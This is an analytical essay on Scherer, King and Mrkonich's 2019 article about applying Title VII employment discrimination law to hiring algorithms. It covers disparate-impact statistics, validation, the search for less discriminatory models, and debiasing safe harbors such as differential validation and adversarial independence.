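# "Applying Old Rules to New Tools": Scherer, King and Mrkonich on Employment Discrimination Law and Hiring Algorithms

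## The article and the discrimination law it starts from

*Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, by Scherer, King and Mrkonich, is a 2019 article in the South Carolina Law Review about how American employment discrimination law applies to algorithms that score or rank job candidates. That law is mainly Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bars employers from discriminating because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Courts and federal agencies developed most of the Title VII rules on employment tests in the 1970s, when the tests were usually written questions on paper. By 2019 employers could buy software that predicted a candidate's performance from a résumé, an application form or data gathered elsewhere, and it was unclear how a court would judge it.

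All three authors then worked at Littler Mendelson, a large law firm that represents employers. Matthew Scherer was an analytics associate, and Allan King and Marko Mrkonich were shareholders, roughly what other firms call partners. Their position shows in the article's starting premise that most employers want a more diverse workforce and that legal uncertainty keeps them from using tools that could help. They support this with their own experience and a few business surveys, including one in which 85% of chief executives with a diversity strategy said it had improved the bottom line. That survey is weak evidence because the executives were judging their own strategies. Most of the legal analysis doesn't depend on the premise, because the same doctrines apply to employers with worse motives.

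King and Mrkonich had already covered part of this subject in 2016. *"Big Data" and the Risk of Employment Discrimination* looked at companies that searched large data sets for anything that correlated with good performance. One company found that liking a particular Japanese manga site was a solid predictor of strong coding. Reading manga doesn't make anyone a better programmer, so the correlation could vanish as soon as programmers moved to another site, and an employer who relied on it would have trouble explaining in court how it related to the job. King and Mrkonich already called such tools a "black box", mostly because vendors guard their algorithms as trade secrets, while the employer who uses them carries the liability. The 2019 article adds a second kind of opacity, which would remain even if the vendor disclosed everything, and proposes a framework for courts and agencies.

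Scherer, King and Mrkonich argue that the old rules fit hiring algorithms so badly that they discourage employers from using them, and that courts and agencies could fix most of the problem by reading Title VII sensibly. Their proposal has three themes. First, judges should use a flexible standard of reasonableness to decide whether a correlation is legally meaningful, since with enough data even a trivial gap passes a fixed test of statistical significance. Second, judges should accept certain techniques for removing bias from a model as "safe harbors", so that using one does not itself count as discrimination against someone else. Third, when an employer defends a tool as related to the job, the defense should depend on the essential and important functions of that particular job, which the employer has to identify through a proper study of the work.

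### How a hiring model is trained

Machine learning means fitting a statistical model to data so that the model can make predictions about new cases. Hiring tools mostly use supervised learning, in which people label each past case with the right answer before training begins. In an example from Scherer and colleagues, an employer has records of 100 current employees' education and years of experience at the time of hire, and labels each record with the employee's latest performance rating. The rating is the target, which the model should predict from the two inputs, education and experience.

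With so little data an ordinary regression would do, as the article concedes. It might look like this:

predicted rating = a + b × education + c × experience

Fitting the model means choosing a, b and c so that the predictions come as close as possible to the 100 actual ratings. The employer can then put a new applicant's education and experience into the formula to predict their rating. The formula is easy to interpret. For example, c is the number of rating points that one more year of experience adds to the prediction for people with the same education.

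Deep learning replaces this formula with a neural network, whose layers each combine and transform the numbers from the layer before. Training slightly adjusts the network's parameters, checks the predictions against the labels, and repeats this thousands or millions of times, until no further small change improves accuracy on the training data. The result is only a local optimum, so a quite different set of parameters might do as well, which matters to a plaintiff looking for a less discriminatory model. The network recombines the inputs so many times that no single parameter corresponds to education or experience. The developer can see every parameter and still be unable to say how much weight the model gives a year of experience. Real tools are even harder to interpret because they may use thousands of attributes, some as remote from the job as web browsing history.

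How much the opacity matters depends on the legal question. An employer can tell from a tool's outputs alone whether it selects fewer women than men. Once a disparity appears, though, the employer must explain how the criteria the tool uses relate to the job, which is harder when the tool is opaque.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII covers two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. Section 703(a) makes it unlawful to fire, refuse to hire or otherwise discriminate against anyone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Employers rarely admit to such a reason, so courts let plaintiffs use circumstantial evidence to show intent. Scherer and colleagues point out that section 703(a) does not explicitly require intent, and they use this gap when they discuss machines,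 which have no intentions. But in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about firefighters' promotions, the Supreme Court majority said that the plaintiff must establish a discriminatory intent or motive.

Disparate impact is discrimination through a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group and is not justified by the job. The 1964 Act did not mention it, but the Supreme Court interpreted the Act to cover it in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). Duke Power required new employees in all but its lowest-paying departments to have a high school diploma or pass a general intelligence test, and it had imposed many of these requirements immediately after the Act passed. The requirements disproportionately excluded black workers, in a region where black children had received an inferior education in segregated schools. The court of appeals upheld the requirements because it found no racial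 purpose, but the Supreme Court reversed. It held that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that an employer may keep such a practice only if it can show that the practice is related to job performance. Duke Power had not shown this for either the diploma or the test.

Four years later, in Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody (1975), the Court organized the doctrine into the three stages that judges still follow. First, the plaintiff must show that a test selects a group of applicants whose racial makeup differs significantly from that of the applicant pool. The employer must then show that the test is job related. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another test would serve the employer's legitimate interest without a similar racial effect.

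Albemarle failed to prove that its tests were job related. The company had compared test scores with supervisors' rankings of employees, and the Court found the standard behind the rankings so vague that no one could know what the supervisors had been judging. The model in the 100-employee example could fail for the same reason. If the ratings in its third column come from supervisors with no common standard, even a very accurate model would predict only the supervisors' opinions.

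In Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio (1989), a suit against two companies that ran salmon canneries in Alaska, the Supreme Court changed the law in employers' favor at every stage of a case. As the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (1990) summarized the ruling, plaintiffs had to show which specific practice caused the disparity, while the employer only had to produce evidence of a justification. The Court held that the burden of persuasion stayed with the plaintiffs at all times. A practice no longer had to be essential to the business if it significantly served legitimate goals, and any alternative the plaintiffs proposed had to be equally effective.

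Congress answered with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII. The employer now has to demonstrate that its practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Plaintiffs must still point to a particular practice, so that piece of Wards Cove largely survived. On alternatives, Congress restored the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Court decided Wards Cove. (The article prints the year as 1984, although its own footnote to the case has the right one.)

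It is therefore fairly clear which side has to prove each issue, but less clear what that side has to show. Congress did not explain how "job related" differs from "consistent with business necessity", and it told courts to ignore all legislative history on the point except one memorandum. The rule on alternatives is also unclear, because the older law that Congress restored had never settled whether an alternative could be slightly less effective than the employer's own test. Courts have seldom decided a case under that rule. King and Mrkonich thought algorithms might change this, because a computer that combines data in innumerable ways will typically produce many near-optimal models, each a little different in accuracy and in its effect on protected groups. A judge would then have to decide how much accuracy, if any, an employer must give up.

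### The Uniform Guidelines

The statute does not specify how large a disparity must be or how to prove that a test is job related. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, addressed both questions in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which it issued in 1978 with the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice. The guidelines were still the main federal guidance when Scherer and colleagues wrote, but the Justice Department declared them unlawful in June 2026, according to the federal Office of Personnel Management.

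The guidelines use the four-fifths rule to measure disparities. If a group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies will generally regard the gap as evidence of adverse impact (another name for disparate impact). For example, if white applicants have the highest selection rate, at 50%, the threshold for every other group is 40%. A smaller gap may still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant. Scherer and colleagues think these exceptions make the rule meaningless. That seems too harsh for small samples, where an exception is sensible because one extra hire can move a group across the threshold. They are right that an employer gets no help when the four-fifths rule and a significance test conflict, and most courts have preferred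 the significance test.

Under the Guidelines, an employer whose selection tool has an adverse impact must validate it by showing evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. If there is no adverse impact, the employer does not have to validate the tool. The Guidelines include three kinds of validity, which a programming job can illustrate. For criterion-related validity, the employer checks whether people who score well on the test also do well on a chosen measure of job performance, called the criterion, such as delivering working programs on time. A test has content validity if it is a representative sample of the job, such as an exercise in writing a program. For construct validity, the employer shows that the test measures a more abstract characteristic, such as logical reasoning, and that this characteristic matters for success in the job.

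Scherer and colleagues consider criterion-related validation the only plausible route for most algorithms. Software that reads résumés does not ask applicants to do any of the work, which rules out content validity, and the Guidelines expect evidence of construct validity to come from criterion studies. A poorly chosen criterion undermines both the tool and the evidence that it is valid, because developers usually train the model to predict the same criterion used to validate it.

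The Guidelines also place more responsibility on employers than the statute does. King and Mrkonich noted that an employer who does a validity study is supposed to investigate less discriminatory alternatives as part of it, whereas in court the plaintiff has to identify one.

### Ricci v. DeStefano and the ban on adjusting scores

An employer who tries to correct a disparity can commit disparate treatment by doing so. New Haven, Connecticut, ran into this problem in 2003. The city needed fire lieutenants and captains, and it paid a consulting company $100,000 to write and run the promotion exams. The consultants studied the jobs by interviewing officers and riding along with them on duty, and they oversampled minority firefighters so that the exams would not unintentionally favor white candidates.

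Of the 77 people who completed the lieutenant exam, 43 were white, 19 black and 15 Hispanic. There were eight vacancies, and the city's rules made the ten highest scorers eligible for immediate promotion. All ten were white. On the separate captain exam, seven white and two Hispanic candidates were eligible. Pass rates for lieutenant were 58% for white candidates, 32% for black candidates and 20% for Hispanic candidates. The black and Hispanic rates were 54% and 34% of the white rate, well below four-fifths.

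Firefighters on both sides threatened to sue, and the city threw out the results. White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed then sued. One of them, Frank Ricci, has dyslexia. He had spent more than $1,000 on study materials and on paying a neighbor to read them onto tape, and he told the city's civil service board that he had studied 8 to 13 hours a day.

The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. The city had rejected the results because the higher scorers were white, and that was a decision made because of race, however good the city's intentions. The Court had to decide whether fear of a disparate impact suit could excuse it. The firefighters argued that it never could, while the city argued that a good-faith belief should be enough. The majority adopted a middle standard from its constitutional cases, under which an employer may take such a step only with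 a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Even a severe statistical disparity does not meet that standard by itself, because an employer is not liable if its test is job related and it has not refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative.

The majority then found that New Haven had no such basis and gave the firefighters judgment without a trial. Scherer and colleagues call that last step dubious, with some reason. The statute requires the employer to prove validity, and nobody had put a criterion-related study into the record, yet the majority seems to have treated the exams as valid or presumptively valid.

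The majority also placed a limit on its holding that is more useful to anyone building an algorithm. Before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Once the employer has announced its criteria and candidates have gone through the process, it may not discard the results on racial grounds without the strong basis in evidence. The majority reasoned that the candidates had legitimate expectations after months of study and considerable expense. Applicants whose résumés are scored by a model have usually invested nothing comparable, so it is unclear how far this reasoning applies to an employer who wants to correct a tool already in use.

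The majority drew support from section 703(l), which Congress added to Title VII in 1991. It forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer would violate it by adding five points to every Hispanic candidate's score or by grading each racial group on a separate curve. The majority reasoned that if an employer cannot rescore a test by race, it certainly cannot discard the whole test to get a better racial distribution.

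Scherer and colleagues read section 703(l) together with the passage on design. A developer who is still building a model has no scores to adjust, so the section's ban, as worded, does not yet apply. Section 703(a) does apply at that stage, but in 2019 no court had squarely decided how much attention to race or sex it permits then. They think quotas and bonus points would surely be unlawful, even if the employer built them in from the start. They propose safe harbors for subtler corrections.

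## Testing an algorithm for disparate impact

Scherer and colleagues keep the three stages of a disparate impact case but change what each side has to show. Most of the changes favor employers, though in one respect the validation stage would be harder for them than it is now.

### How large a gap counts

A significance test measures how easily chance could have produced a gap. For selection rates, a common version is the two-proportion z-test:

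z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups together. The result is the gap between the two groups' rates in standard deviations. Most federal courts treat 1.96 or more as significant, because a gap that large would occur only about 5% of the time if both groups had the same chance of selection.

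Large samples cause trouble because they can make even a small difference statistically significant. Suppose an algorithm selects 10% of men and 9.5% of women. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, p is 0.0975 and the denominator is about 0.0133, so z is 0.005 / 0.0133, or about 0.4, which chance could easily explain. With 50,000 applicants of each sex, the denominator shrinks to about 0.00188 and z rises to about 2.7, which is significant. The women's rate is still 95% of the men's, far above the four-fifths threshold.

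Scherer and colleagues also say that a very small difference, such as half a percentage point, may be significant with thousands of observations. At the rates above, a gap that size would be significant only with about 27,000 applicants per group. A few thousand are enough only when selection rates are very low, and then half a point can be a large relative difference. If an employer with 4,000 applicants of each sex selects 40 men (1%) and 20 women (0.5%), z is about 2.6 and the ratio of the selection rates is 0.5.

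*Jones v. City of Boston* was a similar case, about black police officers who had lost their jobs because of hair tests for cocaine. Judge Kayatta (2014) wrote the opinion for a federal appeals court. Over eight years, 55 of 4,222 tests on black officers and cadets came back positive, compared with 30 of 10,885 on white ones, a difference of more than seven standard deviations. The trial judge had still ruled for the police department under the four-fifths rule, because about 98.7% of the black group and 99.7% of the white group had passed, a ratio of 0.99.

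The appeals court reversed. Kayatta accepted that with enough data a trivial gap becomes statistically significant, but he found no accepted way to measure whether a gap is "practically significant" and thought judges would end up applying a know-it-when-you-see-it standard. The four-fifths rule didn't solve the problem, because a department that fired 90 of its 500 black officers and none of its 1,200 white officers would satisfy it, since 82% of the black officers would have kept their jobs. He also thought the later stages of a case protect employers well enough. An employer can still defend a practice that serves a real need, and if it serves none, there is little reason to keep it just because it harms few people.

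Scherer and colleagues would replace the significance rule with a reasonableness test. A judge would consider the size of the gap and the number of people affected, and decide whether a reasonable fact-finder could conclude that the tool systematically disadvantages a group. Statistical significance would be one factor, alongside a measure of magnitude such as an odds ratio. The change is meant to spare employers the cost of validating a tool when the gap is meaningless.

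Judges already apply reasonableness tests throughout the law, as the article points out, and some have also considered the size of a disparity. In *Apsley v. Boeing* (2012), an age discrimination case, another appeals court rejected a claim partly because the companies had hired over 99% as many older workers as would be expected without discrimination. *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston* (Stenger, 2015) also argues for considering practical significance.

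The reasonableness test would make rulings less predictable, and *Jones* is a good case for judging by how much. Black officers passed the hair test at 99% of the white rate, yet they were nearly five times as likely to fail it. The reasonableness test doesn't settle which of those numbers matters, so a judge could rule either way. This is awkward for Scherer and colleagues, whose main complaint in the article is that legal uncertainty keeps employers away from useful tools. They suggest that agencies could restore some certainty by publishing benchmarks for magnitude. This seems workable for hiring algorithms that select a modest share of applicants, since the ratio of selection rates then describes the harm fairly well, but it works badly for a screen that nearly everyone passes.

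Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, applied such a combined standard to real hiring algorithms. They studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, had screened every application by scoring how the applicant played online games. The researchers counted adverse impact only where a gap both failed the four-fifths rule and had a z of at least 1.96.

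Across all applications, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The data include more than 150,000 applications from black candidates, so chance cannot explain the gap. The pooled figures therefore pass the four-fifths rule but fail a significance test, as Scherer and colleagues would predict. Pooling hid larger disparities in particular jobs. Of the 772 positions with enough data on black applicants, 17.6% had an adverse impact on them, or 10.6% after correcting for the number of tests. That 10.6% of positions received about a quarter of black candidates' applications. The true numbers may be higher, because most applicants did not report their race.

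An average position drew about 2,400 applications, only a small share of them from black candidates. At that scale a trivial gap will rarely be statistically significant. Trivial gaps can become significant in pooled data, as the article warns, and perhaps for a retailer that hires tens of thousands of cashiers with one model. But for most of these positions the bigger risk was missing a disparity.

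### Validating the tool

For most algorithms, validation means a criterion-related study, which starts with a job analysis. Trained professionals interview workers and supervisors, read training manuals and watch people work. They then break the job into tasks and skills and judge how important each one is. The employer uses this analysis to choose the criteria that the tool should predict.

When courts reject these studies, it is usually because the criterion is bad, not because the correlation is weak. Chicago once validated a skills test by showing that people who did well on it also did well on a second test, without evidence that the second test measured the job. Scherer and colleagues describe a district attorney who wants to predict which lawyers will be good prosecutors. The office can easily get reliable figures on how many cases each prosecutor tries and wins. But the best prosecutors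 may take the hardest cases, and so try and win fewer. A model that predicted win rates perfectly could therefore favor lawyers who avoid difficult work.

The people in the study should also resemble the people who will apply. Albemarle Paper studied experienced white workers, while its applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white. An algorithm's training data can easily have the same flaw, since it largely describes people the employer has already hired.

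Algorithms are more prone than paper tests to relying on chance correlations. Test writers include a question because they have some reason to think it bears on the job, while a training algorithm uses whatever correlates with the criterion. With thousands of attributes, some will correlate by chance. If 1,000 attributes have nothing to do with performance, about 50 of them will still pass a significance test at the 5% level. Developers can catch many of these by checking the model on data they kept out of training, but Scherer and colleagues doubt that such checks catch them all.

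Construct-irrelevant variance is harder to catch. It is variation in scores caused by something other than the ability a test is meant to measure, such as when a mathematics test partly measures how well people read English. In the article's main example, a company trains a tool to recognize good software engineers, and its best current engineers are mostly white men. These men will probably share some characteristics unrelated to engineering, and the tool will learn to give higher scores to candidates who have them. It will then be less accurate for women and nonwhite candidates. The candidates it recommends from those groups may score well because they resemble the current staff, so the company may miss the most able ones. Checking the model on held-back data from the same workforce won't reveal the problem, because those data contain the same pattern.

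This could easily happen with the pymetrics models. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the vendor trained each model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random profiles in its database. Such a model learns which traits set the current employees apart, whether or not those traits make them good at the job. The study did not measure how well the models predicted performance, so it can't show how often they relied on traits unrelated to performance.

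Scherer and colleagues would require an employer to prove five things:

1. The criteria represent essential and important functions of the job, which the employer identified through an adequate job analysis.
2. The employer did not use criteria for nonessential functions to screen candidates out.
3. The employer gave the criteria reasonable weights when combining them into the model's target.
4. The tool's output correlates with performance on the criteria.
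5. The employer made reasonable efforts to keep out construct-irrelevant factors that correlate with protected status.

Judges would generally defer to the employer on which functions matter and how to weight them. But the fifth requirement could make a case harder to defend, as *Jones* shows. The officers' experts said that cocaine from a person's surroundings binds more readily to black people's hair, so the test could produce false positives for people who had never used the drug. Such errors would be construct-irrelevant variance. When the case came back on appeal, Kayatta (2016) held in *Jones v. City of Boston* that the test was job related anyway, because it correctly cleared the great majority of officers. Under the fifth requirement, the department would also have had to show what it had done about the possible false positives.

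The second requirement comes from disability law. An employer could use an essential function to exclude candidates, but could use a merely important one only to score or rank them. When there are few openings, however, ranking also excludes people. If 1,000 people apply for ten jobs, a ranking excludes 990 of them, and where many candidates do equally well on the essential functions, a merely important one will decide who makes the top ten. The article applies the limit to algorithms that screen people out "in form or effect", which seems to cover that ranking. The limit may be meant only to prevent a low score on a merely important function from excluding someone by itself. That would be a clearer rule, but it would help only candidates whose other scores are high enough to make up for the low one.

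The EEOC's Uniform Guidelines are stricter about ranking than about screening, so evidence that supports using a test as pass/fail may not be enough to support ranking people by their scores. This makes statistical sense because ranking depends on small differences in score being meaningful, while a pass mark only has to separate qualified people from unqualified ones. The Guidelines are compatible with the position of Scherer and colleagues, who are concerned with which functions count, while the Guidelines address how strong the evidence must be. But an employer who reads only the article might think ranking is the safer choice.

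### Less discriminatory alternatives

A neural network will often have a less discriminatory alternative, because the local optimum that training reaches depends on where it started. Two runs on the same data can produce equally accurate models that select different people. Scherer and colleagues worry that a plaintiff could rework the employer's model until it had less adverse impact. They would let a court order the employer to use the better model from then on, but they think making the employer pay for not having used a model it didn't know about would be punitive.

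To win a retrospective challenge to a valid tool, a plaintiff would have to show that the employer "considered and rejected" another modeling method that would have served the employer's legitimate interests, reasonably improved the selection rate of the plaintiff's group, and not unreasonably reduced the employer's ability to pick the best candidates. A large improvement in the group's selection rate could justify some loss of accuracy, but a tiny one could not.

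Title VII's wording is only that the employer "refuses to adopt" the alternative. In the second *Jones* appeal, Kayatta gave several possible meanings of this phrase. If it meant that the employer must know the alternative would meet its needs with less impact, plaintiffs would in effect have to prove intentional discrimination, which disparate impact law does not require. The court left the other readings open and followed earlier cases that required the employer to have had an opportunity to adopt the alternative. In June 2003 the officers' expert had signed an affidavit proposing that the department follow each positive hair test with a series of random urine tests. The court held that only officers whom the department selected for dismissal or suspension after receiving this proposal could still win.

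This is close to what Scherer and colleagues want on timing, since the employer is not liable for the period before the alternative was available to it. But in *Jones* a jury could find a refusal just from the department's continued use of the hair test. The officers did not have to prove that anyone at the department had considered the proposal and turned it down. The "considered and rejected" test is narrower and comes close to the knowledge requirement that the court found hard to reconcile with the statute.

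It also gives employers a reason not to look for alternatives. Suppose one employer trains a single model and uses it, while another trains 50 and picks the most accurate. The second employer has 49 rejected alternatives in its files, any of which might help a plaintiff, while the first has none. The Guidelines create the opposite incentive, because an employer that has made a reasonable effort to find alternatives may keep using its validated tool until the tool is due for review.

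Scherer and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say a plaintiff would have a disparate treatment claim if an employer, intending to discriminate, manipulated the starting conditions or consciously chose not to search further where a search would have been reasonable. That would cover an employer who avoids searching in order to keep women out, but probably not one who avoids it to save money or because a lawyer advised against creating evidence. The latter cases are more likely, and disparate impact law exists largely because intent is so hard to prove.

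A further gap arises when a vendor builds the model. A pymetrics client influenced its model mainly by choosing which employees would serve as examples. If the vendor trained a fairer version and discarded it, the employer never considered that version. Plaintiffs would also struggle to find out about such a version. Even with millions of the vendor's records, Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether less discriminatory models had been available, because they could not see how pymetrics had developed the ones it used.

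Later research supports the article's description of the problem more than its solution. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, with some effort, a developer can almost certainly find a model that is as accurate as the original but has less disparate impact. Finding the *least* discriminatory model is much harder. If a search for a less discriminatory model usually succeeds, it is hard to see why an employer who skips it should be better off.

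Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that the worry about plaintiffs is also justified. By the time of a lawsuit, the plaintiff can see both the data the employer used for development and the people who later applied. Consider a rule that selects everyone with a good outcome in the development data and everyone in the later pool. It is perfectly accurate on the development data and produces no disparity in the later pool, but it is useless for hiring. More realistic models can also fit past data so closely that they do badly on new applicants. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court can't rely on measured performance alone and has to judge whether the proposed model would reasonably work on future applicants, partly by comparing its complexity with the original's. This would deal with opportunistic alternatives without making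 liability depend on what the employer happened to consider.

The remaining worry is that a search could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, name Scherer and colleagues among the skeptics on this point and offer a stopping rule. The developer first sets a cost c for training one more model and a value b for each unit of reduction in disparity. It then keeps retraining, considering only models accurate enough to use, and stops once

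b × (expected reduction in disparity from one more model) ≤ c

The developer doesn't know the expected reduction, so the method calculates an upper limit on it that holds with high probability. A company could show this limit to a court as evidence that it had searched enough. In tests on credit and housing data, the gains fell to hundredths of a percent per new model after about 60 models, and in several cases they were extremely small after fewer than ten.

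Hays and colleagues did not test their method on hiring data, and their guarantee covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, so an employer could get a certificate for a model trained on a bad criterion. The employer also chooses b, so one that places little value on reducing disparity can stop searching almost immediately. A court would then have to decide whether that value was reasonable. Still, if 60 runs are typically enough, a duty to make a reasonable search would be a modest burden for many employers.

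## Disparate treatment and the correction of biased models

An employer can defend a tool that has a disparate impact by validating it, but proof that a tool predicts performance is no defense to disparate treatment. Employers therefore need to know whether a model that never receives an applicant's sex or race can still discriminate because of it, and whether correcting such a model counts as discrimination against someone else.

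### When a model reconstructs a protected trait

A model trained without the sex column can still infer a person's sex if the data include enough other attributes. This is called redundant encoding. Scherer and colleagues imagine a tool that does this with 99.9% accuracy from height, weight, college and recent clothing purchases, and then systematically scores women lower. Salem, Desai and Gupta recount in *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022) that Amazon developed a cruder version, a screening algorithm that penalized résumés containing the word "women's", but never used it.

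Courts already treat some traits that are bound up with sex, such as conforming to gender norms, as equivalent to sex itself. How far this extends is unclear. One federal court distinguished a "proxy" for a protected trait from something that merely correlates with it, but nobody knows where the line is. Scherer and colleagues ask whether a variable would count as a proxy if its R² with the protected trait were 0.99, 0.8 or 0.5. (R² is the share of the variation in one variable that another accounts for.)

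Checking whether an attribute still predicts performance among women alone and among men alone would probably be a better test than a cutoff on R². If clothing purchases predict ratings in the whole workforce but not within either sex, the model is using them only as a stand-in for sex. A cutoff could miss a neural network that reconstructs sex from hundreds of attributes, each only weakly correlated with it. It could also flag attributes that matter to the job, such as a firefighter's upper-body strength, because they differ a great deal between men and women.

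### Liability without a human motive

In *Employing AI* (2018), the law professor Charles Sullivan discussed a possible loophole. If disparate treatment requires intent and a machine has none, an employer might escape liability for a classification that nobody programmed. Scherer and colleagues think this worry is misplaced, mainly because section 703(a) forbids decisions made "because of" a protected trait, a phrase about causation rather than state of mind.

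The text supports them, but the case law is less helpful. *Ricci* requires a discriminatory motive, though the Court found one in a city trying to avoid discrimination. So the motive need not be hostile, but someone at the employer apparently has to be considering race. That requirement doesn't help a woman whose employer didn't know its model had reconstructed her sex.

The Supreme Court's later decision in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) also complicates the causal argument. The Court explained causation under Title VII as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. If sex is not an input, changing only an applicant's sex does not change the score. The applicant would have to argue that height, college and clothing should change along with sex, which *Bostock* did not address.

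Scherer and colleagues also rely on the "cat's paw" cases, in which an unbiased employer is liable because it uncritically followed a biased subordinate's recommendation. They doubt that a court would excuse an employer for uncritically following a machine. But in those cases the intent comes from the subordinate's animus, and an algorithm has none. The analogy works better with their further point that people label the training data. If supervisors rated women lower out of prejudice and the model learned from those ratings, the supervisors are the biased subordinates. The analogy fails if the ratings were fair and the model only learned what a mostly male workforce had in common.

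Scherer, King and Mrkonich also point out that tort law treats a result as intended if the actor was substantially certain it would follow. This would cover an employer who audits a tool, sees that it tracks sex and keeps using it. But the Supreme Court rejected that definition of intent for constitutional cases in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979). Under *Feeney*, the decision must have been made because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it.

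Sullivan's worry therefore still applies where the employer didn't know. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, has since gone further. In an article that The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) summarizes, she argues that it is almost impossible to prove that an algorithm discriminated "because of" a protected trait. The employer would still face a disparate impact claim, but Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination.

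### Differential validation and the push-up test

In September 2020 the Labor Department's office for federal contractors announced a $3 million settlement with Microsoft over hiring disparities against Asian applicants. Salem and colleagues note that the same office had written to Microsoft out of concern that its plan to double its number of Black managers and senior staff might discriminate by race. Scherer and colleagues propose two techniques as safe harbors for employers, who can face scrutiny both for disparities and for trying to correct them.

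One way to correct a biased model is differential validation, which means making sure a tool can tell stronger performers from weaker ones within every demographic group. The developer tries a combination of attributes, measures how well the resulting scores correlate with performance in each group, adjusts the weights, and repeats until the correlations are similar. With paper tests this was too laborious, so employers who wanted to correct for group differences adjusted the scores afterwards, which section 703(l) now forbids. Scherer and colleagues argue that differential validation escapes that ban because it happens during development and aims at equal accuracy rather than equal scores. Selection rates will often remain unequal, for example where men have had more chances to gain relevant experience.

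This seems the more defensible of the two safe harbors, but it is hard to carry out where it is most needed. If the training data include 30 women and the correlation between score and performance among them is 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.60, so the tool might be useless for women or excellent. A developer can also equalize the correlations by making the tool worse for men without improving it for women.

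Scherer and colleagues cite as precedent a case about a police fitness test in Erie, Pennsylvania. Applicants had 90 seconds to run an obstacle course and then do 17 push-ups and a set of sit-ups. About 87% of women failed, compared with 29% of men, according to PLANSPONSOR's *PA City's Police Test Ruled Invalid*. The Justice Department sued, and one of its experts testified that a woman who did as many push-ups as a man would be expected to perform better on the job. The city replied that a lower requirement for women would be unlawful gender norming. The court disagreed, because different numbers of push-ups would be "the same standard in terms of predicted success".

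The expert was describing something other than differential validity, as a footnote in the article makes clear. Differential validity means that the correlation between score and performance differs between groups. Differential prediction means that the regression lines differ, so the same score predicts different performance. One can occur without the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

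predicted performance of men = 50 + push-ups

predicted performance of women = 60 + push-ups

and that the correlation is 0.4 in both groups. Differential validation would find nothing to correct. Yet a city that wanted a predicted performance of 67 would have to ask for 17 push-ups from men and only 7 from women.

Correcting this requires the extra ten points in the women's formula. But those are bonus points for being a woman, which Scherer and colleagues rule out even at the design stage. *Erie* therefore supports a correction they reject and has little bearing on the one they propose.

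*United States v. City of Erie* (2005) is also a weak precedent. It is a trial court ruling from the Western District of Pennsylvania that predates *Ricci*. The city lost because it could not show that the push-ups and sit-ups were valid or that its passing standard matched the minimum the job required, and no man was suing over an easier test for women. The court's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Court held that an accurate prediction about women as a group did not justify treating individual women differently.

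Courts have been more lenient about physical tests. Levin (2018), in *Gender-Normed Physical-Ability Tests Under Title VII*, notes that some courts have approved different requirements for men and women as a way to keep a fitness test while reducing its impact. *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016) was the first appeals court decision to rule directly on the question. An FBI trainee sued after he failed to do the 30 push-ups required of men, when women needed only 14. The court held that an employer may set different numbers if they reflect physiological differences and are equally hard for both sexes to meet. Because that reasoning depends on physiological differences between the sexes, it doesn't extend easily to race or to the screening of résumés.

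### Statistical independence

The other proposed safe harbor would make a tool's output independent of the protected trait. Scherer and colleagues take the method from *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2016), by Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey of the University of Edinburgh. The developer trains two algorithms against each other. The predictor estimates performance, while the adversary receives the predictor's internal representation of each candidate and tries to infer the candidate's sex or race. Whenever the adversary succeeds, the predictor pays a penalty. In simplified form, the predictor is trained to minimize

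prediction error − λ × adversary's error

where λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for independence. Over many rounds the predictor reduces the weight of attributes that reveal the trait and relies more on those that don't. Training ideally ends when the adversary can do no better than chance.

Scherer and colleagues say that the legal benchmark should be *conditional* independence, meaning that protected status and the tool's output are independent once the tool's input variables are known. They call this "the antithesis of disparate treatment". But any deterministic model that leaves out the protected trait meets this condition automatically. In the earlier regression on education and experience, anyone who knows an applicant's education and experience can calculate the score exactly, so learning the applicant's sex adds no information about it. The same is true of the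 tool that infers sex from height, weight, college and clothing, so it could reject every woman it identified and still qualify for the safe harbor.

The adversary enforces a different condition, marginal independence, which is what Edwards and Storkey say they mean by fairness in a sentence the article itself quotes. For a score used to compare men and women, it requires that

P(score ≥ t | woman) = P(score ≥ t | man) for every cutoff t

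In other words, wherever the employer sets the cutoff, the tool selects the same share of women as of men.

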